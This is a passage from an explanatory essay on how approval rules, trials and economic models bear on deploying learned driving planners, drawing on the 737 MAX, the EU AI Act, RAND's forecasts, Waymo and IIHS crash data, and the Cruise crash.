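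The Boeing 737 MAX shows how changes can grow between reviews. In Boeing's first design, the function that later contributed to both crashes could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the function act at low speed. In 2019, an international panel of regulators examined the certification and found that the FAA had not fully understood how the function had changed. The panel recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

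Approval rules also gave Boeing a reason to revise an old aircraft. A revised design can meet some older safety requirements if the newer ones would be impractical, and airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX with little extra training. A completely new aircraft would have had to meet all the current requirements, and pilots would have needed full training. The same rules spare manufacturers from proving again what decades of service have shown, which is a real benefit when the old parts are sound.

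Regulators can make it easier to approve a safety improvement. In 2014, the FAA simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators in small aircraft. These warn pilots before a loss of lift, which often leads to fatal accidents, but few owners had installed one. To qualify, an indicator had to supplement the existing instruments, not replace them. A learned planner that takes over control would not meet a similar condition.

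### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess them against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight before putting them on the market. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with these requirements and the provider did not plan it at the first assessment.

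The Act explicitly exempts systems that keep learning in use from counting a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change plan, but an outside body doesn't always review the planned changes. The provider usually carries out the assessment itself for AI that acts as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. This keeps the cost of a new assessment down, but there may be no independent check of whether the planned changes are sensible.

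A series of small changes could avoid a new assessment if none of them affected compliance on its own. The provider must still keep the system compliant and monitor it after sale, so the combined effect of the changes matters legally. The Act sets no numerical limit on cumulative change, but it requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how to treat a series of changes.

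An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including those in traffic and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval systems, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for them.

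Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Without this exemption, companies might have had to withdraw working systems that they could not assess in time. But the exemption gives companies a reason to keep old systems. If a city's traffic control software is exempt, its provider can keep selling minor updates without meeting the new requirements, while a safer learned replacement would have to meet all of them. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to market systems that will qualify for the exemption in the listed uses, and 12 more months for AI in products.

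## When does waiting do more harm than early use?

Approval rules, long trials and an operator's own caution can all keep a worse component in service. The people an earlier switch would have saved can't be identified, so this harm gets less attention than a crash caused by new software. Researchers have tried to estimate this harm for self-driving cars, and economists have worked out when a slow start does more good than harm.

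### RAND's forecast of 2017

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the research institute RAND, compares two policies for selling self-driving cars to the public. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are 75% or 90% safer. The report models US road deaths under both policies in 500 possible futures, which differ in how fast self-driving cars improve, how quickly people buy them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become.

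In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the early policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
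| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| They drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars improve faster when they drive more. But in these two futures, early release produces nearly perfect cars only five years sooner. Much of the difference in lives saved therefore seems to come from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier. The hypothetical fleet has less reason to hurry on this account, because it can replace its planner with a download.

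Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, so the early scenario was wrong as a forecast from the start. Waymo opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix that year. In 2024 its cars drove about 40 million miles without a driver, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The totals in the table are therefore out of date, but the comparison between the two policies could still hold.

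A policy of early release also requires knowing that the cars are 10% safer. For the fleet, this would mean a planner with 1.8 injury crashes per million miles instead of 2. An ordinary statistical test would need about 300 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which would take all 4,000 cars 500 days. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

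### Robotaxis and human drivers

We can now compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers, but not with that of another planner in the same car. The table separates Waymo's own figures from those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports the IIHS figures.

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
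|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 270 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | Not given | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 95% fewer | Not compared |
| Deaths | No separate figure | None |

Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, but human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers in the same cities had 4.06. For injury crashes, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

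The study is independent, but its mileage data come from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suspects that inconsistent police reporting in San Francisco may be part of the reason. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two such crashes there.

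Empty cars make the injury figures look better because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all robotaxi operators and found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. They don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often.

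Empty trips also add traffic. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, Waymo's rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles becomes 0.56 per million miles with a passenger. This is still well below the human rate, which would also be higher by this measure for taxis that drive empty between fares.

The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. An analysis of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a harder standard, new human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars over 25.3 million miles. All these results come mainly from city streets that Waymo had mapped beforehand, a limit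 that Quartz (2026) also mentions. The IIHS study excludes freeways.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths but consists mostly of injuries, so the 95% reduction is compatible with a much smaller reduction in deaths, or none.

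A regulator that had required 275 million death-free miles before allowing driverless rides would still have been waiting in June 2026. By then, Waymo estimates, its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. But Waymo's cars already had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers when IIHS measured them, which is closer to the stricter of Kalra and Groves's policies. Their record therefore doesn't show that it would have been wise to release cars that were only 10% safer.

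### A trial over a billion miles

The fleet operator doesn't have such a record for its learned planner. The incumbent has 2 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose the learned planner's rate is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the operator wants to minimise crashes over the next billion miles, or about 4.6 years.

With the incumbent planner, the fleet would have 2,000 injury crashes. If the operator replaces it immediately and never switches back, the fleet would have either 1,000 or 4,000. The average is 2,500, so immediate replacement adds 500 expected crashes.

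Now suppose the operator tries the new planner for 10 million miles and then uses whichever planner is better for the other 990 million. If the new planner is good, the total is 1,000 crashes. If it is bad, there are 40 crashes during the trial and 1,980 afterwards with the old planner, for a total of 2,020. The average is 1,510, which is 490 fewer than with the old planner alone.

The operator can reliably identify the better planner from the trial, because there would be about 10 injury crashes if the new planner is better and about 40 if it is worse. If the operator rolls back the new planner at 22 or more injury crashes, it will make the wrong choice less than once in a thousand trials.

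However, the figure of 490 applies only if no cars have to wait for the trial to end, which means all 4,000 must take part. The trial would then last 17 days. If 5% of the fleet takes part, it lasts 333 days, and the other 3,800 cars drive 190 million miles with the old planner in the meantime.

| Choice | Injury crashes if the new rate is 1 | Injury crashes if it is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
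| Keep the incumbent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Replace at once and never go back | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Trial in 4,000 cars (17 days) | 1,000 | 2,020 | 1,510 |
| Trial in 1,000 cars (67 days) | 1,030 | 2,020 | 1,525 |
| Trial in 200 cars (333 days) | 1,190 | 2,020 | 1,605 |

Running the trial in 200 cars instead of 4,000 adds 95 expected crashes. Running it in 1,000 cars adds only 15, and it avoids putting an untested planner in every car during a single spell of weather. A sequential test that requires odds of 999 to 1 would take about 4.3 million miles on average to clear a good planner, so a 200-car trial would finish about six months earlier.

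The best choice also depends on how confident the operator is beforehand that the new planner is the good one. The trial in 200 cars leads to fewer expected crashes unless the operator is more than about 91% sure, in which case even immediate, irreversible replacement is better.

The trial provides almost no information about deaths. If the incumbent causes one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only 0.1 deaths in 10 million miles. Suppose the new planner has half as many injury crashes but three times as many deaths, because its crashes happen at higher speeds. It would have a 74% chance of completing the trial without a death. Over the billion miles, adopting it would prevent about 1,000 injury crashes and cause about 20 additional deaths.

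Even across the whole fleet, a death would then occur only about every 56 days, compared with every 167 days for the incumbent, so the difference could take a year or more to recognise. Recording the speed and angle of each crash during the trial would give an earlier warning, since fast crashes are more likely to be fatal.

### Economic models of gradual adoption

The trial is worthwhile because the operator can learn from driving how good the planner is and can go back to the old one. Economists disagree about how far similar assumptions hold for AI as a whole, so they give different advice on how fast to adopt it.

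Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be harmful, an event they call a disaster, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

gain from using it this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens

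As years pass without a disaster, the estimated risk falls and more sectors should switch to the new technology. In one example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one does happen, it takes 20 years on average, and half the sectors then using the technology can't switch back. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. In this example, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster.

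In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more harm when people misuse it, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those of all later years. This holds only if the possible harm is larger than what the technology produces. If the harm is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger just as fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and studies the opposite case, in which only real use reveals harm. There are two periods. If users can go back, the expected value of full use in the first period is

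(b − μ × d) + δ × (1 − μ) × b

Here b is the benefit in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight of the second period. The first part is the expected result while society is still learning. The second is the later benefit, which society gets only if no harm has appeared.

The fleet's trial fits this formula. Per million miles, the benefit is 1 crash avoided. If the planner is bad, the damage is 3 crashes, for a net loss of 2. With equal chances, the expected damage is 1.5 crashes, so 10 million miles of trial add 10 × (1.5 − 1), or 5 expected crashes. Over the next 990 million miles, expected crashes fall by 990 × 0.5, or 495, which leaves the 490 calculated above. Early use can therefore be worthwhile even if it does harm on average at first.

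Gans finds that a partial start is often best when users can't go back. For example, with a benefit of 1, a damage of 3, a 25% chance of harm and a second period that counts 90% as much as the first, full use at once is best under his payoff formula if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, the best starting level is about 78%, because any harm from first-period adoption continues in the second.

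Gans also discusses a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in which developers can run a "beta test" before release. Their paper compares the value of such tests to the developer and to society, which can differ because a company that doesn't pay for all the harm has less reason to look for it. Gans stresses that a beta test reveals harm without actual adoption, but Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, group this model with those in which society learns through use. Both views are reasonable, because a test needs some users but not general release.

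Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They assume a company knows more than the regulator and gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The policy with the best worst-case result is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in. For the fleet, a regulator might allow 200 cars at first and 1,000 after good results. The company may expand more slowly. But the model leaves out companies that are more cautious than society would want, for example because they fear bad publicity, and a cap can't make them move faster.

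| Model | How society learns about harm | Can users go back? | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Only some | Slow at first, then faster |
| Gans, reversible case | People use the technology | Yes | Full use at once, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, irreversible case | People use the technology | No | Often a partial start |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both | No | As fast as a moving cap allows |

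In these models, a technology is irreversible if its harm continues after people discover it. A death in a trial is also permanent, but it counts as damage rather than irreversibility, and a rollback still prevents the next one. A downloaded planner is therefore close to Gans's reversible case, and a hip implant to his irreversible one. Neither fits the assumption that time alone is enough to reveal harm, since injury rates appear only when people use the product. An operator can still learn by waiting if another company uses a similar planner, but that company's passengers and neighbours then bear the risk.

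Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning and consider the values in their example very uncertain. All these models were written for AI across the economy, so their numbers don't apply to a car's planner.

### People who did not choose the trial

Pedestrians can't avoid encountering cars with experimental planners, although passengers can refuse to ride in them. In medicine, researchers normally need each patient's consent, even for a treatment they expect to work.

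Supporters of early use reply that pedestrians never agreed to the old planner or to human drivers either, so if the new planner is safer, refusing a trial also exposes them to a risk they did not choose. This reply works only if the new planner is expected to be at least as safe during the trial itself. The example above does not meet this condition, because the trial adds 5 expected crashes. The benefit goes to people who meet the cars later.

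The operator can change this by restraining the planner. If supervisors reduced the bad planner's rate from 4 to 2.5 while the good planner stayed at 1, the average during the trial would be 1.75, below the incumbent's 2. People near the trial cars would then be slightly safer on average than people elsewhere. Without such restraints, the new planner would need at least a two-in-three chance of being the good one to keep the average at or below 2.

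A city can't ask every pedestrian to consent to driverless cars, but its residents can decide together. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. A vote would give people a say in a risk they share, but it could also keep out cars that prevent injuries. If the majority approved the cars, those who voted no would still be exposed to the risk.

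### Average gains and harm to particular groups

Suppose the new planner reduces all injury crashes from 2 to 1 per million miles but raises those involving cyclists from 0.1 to 0.3. Over a billion miles, that means 1,000 fewer injury crashes in total but 200 more involving cyclists. Someone who cares only about the total would adopt the planner. Cyclists could object that it puts them at greater risk to make people in cars safer.

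The trial would probably not settle the matter. In 10 million miles, we would expect the old planner to have one crash with a cyclist and the new one to have three, but the old planner would have three or more about 8% of the time.

Crash data leave some doubt about whether Waymo's cars are safer for every group of road users. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. In the smaller IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher.

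A rule that no group may be worse off is impractical because an operator can always divide people into more groups until one looks worse by chance. It would also block a planner that saved many lives but slightly increased a minor risk for a few people. A more practical rule would name the groups beforehand, limit the added risk for each, and keep the new planner off certain streets while engineers correct a problem. In the example, the operator could keep the old planner on streets with many cyclists and still prevent most of the other crashes, as long as the old planner remains available.

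### Lost public trust and Cruise

Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right time for release was probably when performance was somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

This argument for delay depends on how long the backlash would last. Suppose the fleet's new planner is good, and releasing it now instead of after six more months of tests raises the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points. Waiting would lead to about 110 preventable crashes. A one-year ban would lead to about 219, so raising its chance by 10 points adds about 22 expected crashes, and waiting does more harm. If the ban lasted for the whole billion miles, the higher chance of a ban would add 100 expected crashes, and the two choices would do nearly equal harm.

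A backlash can end a programme, as happened at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues count the Cruise crash as one of two that reduced public confidence enough to shut down a programme. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

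The Cruise crash did not halt the whole industry, so Kalra's worst case did not happen. The IIHS figures imply that Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and about 40 million in 2024, the year after Cruise withdrew. By July 2026, Waymo was serving the public in more than ten cities. It might have grown faster without the crash, or it might have gained from the loss of a competitor.

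It is also unclear how much of the backlash the crash itself caused. California's regulator accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal authorities. A longer test period might have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian, but not the company's failure to report it honestly.

IIHS found 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 serious enough to report to police, compared with 16 for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company could tell whether its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers. An operator can publish its mileage and crashes from the first day of a trial, without delaying the trial, so that the public can judge it by its overall record and not only by its worst crash.
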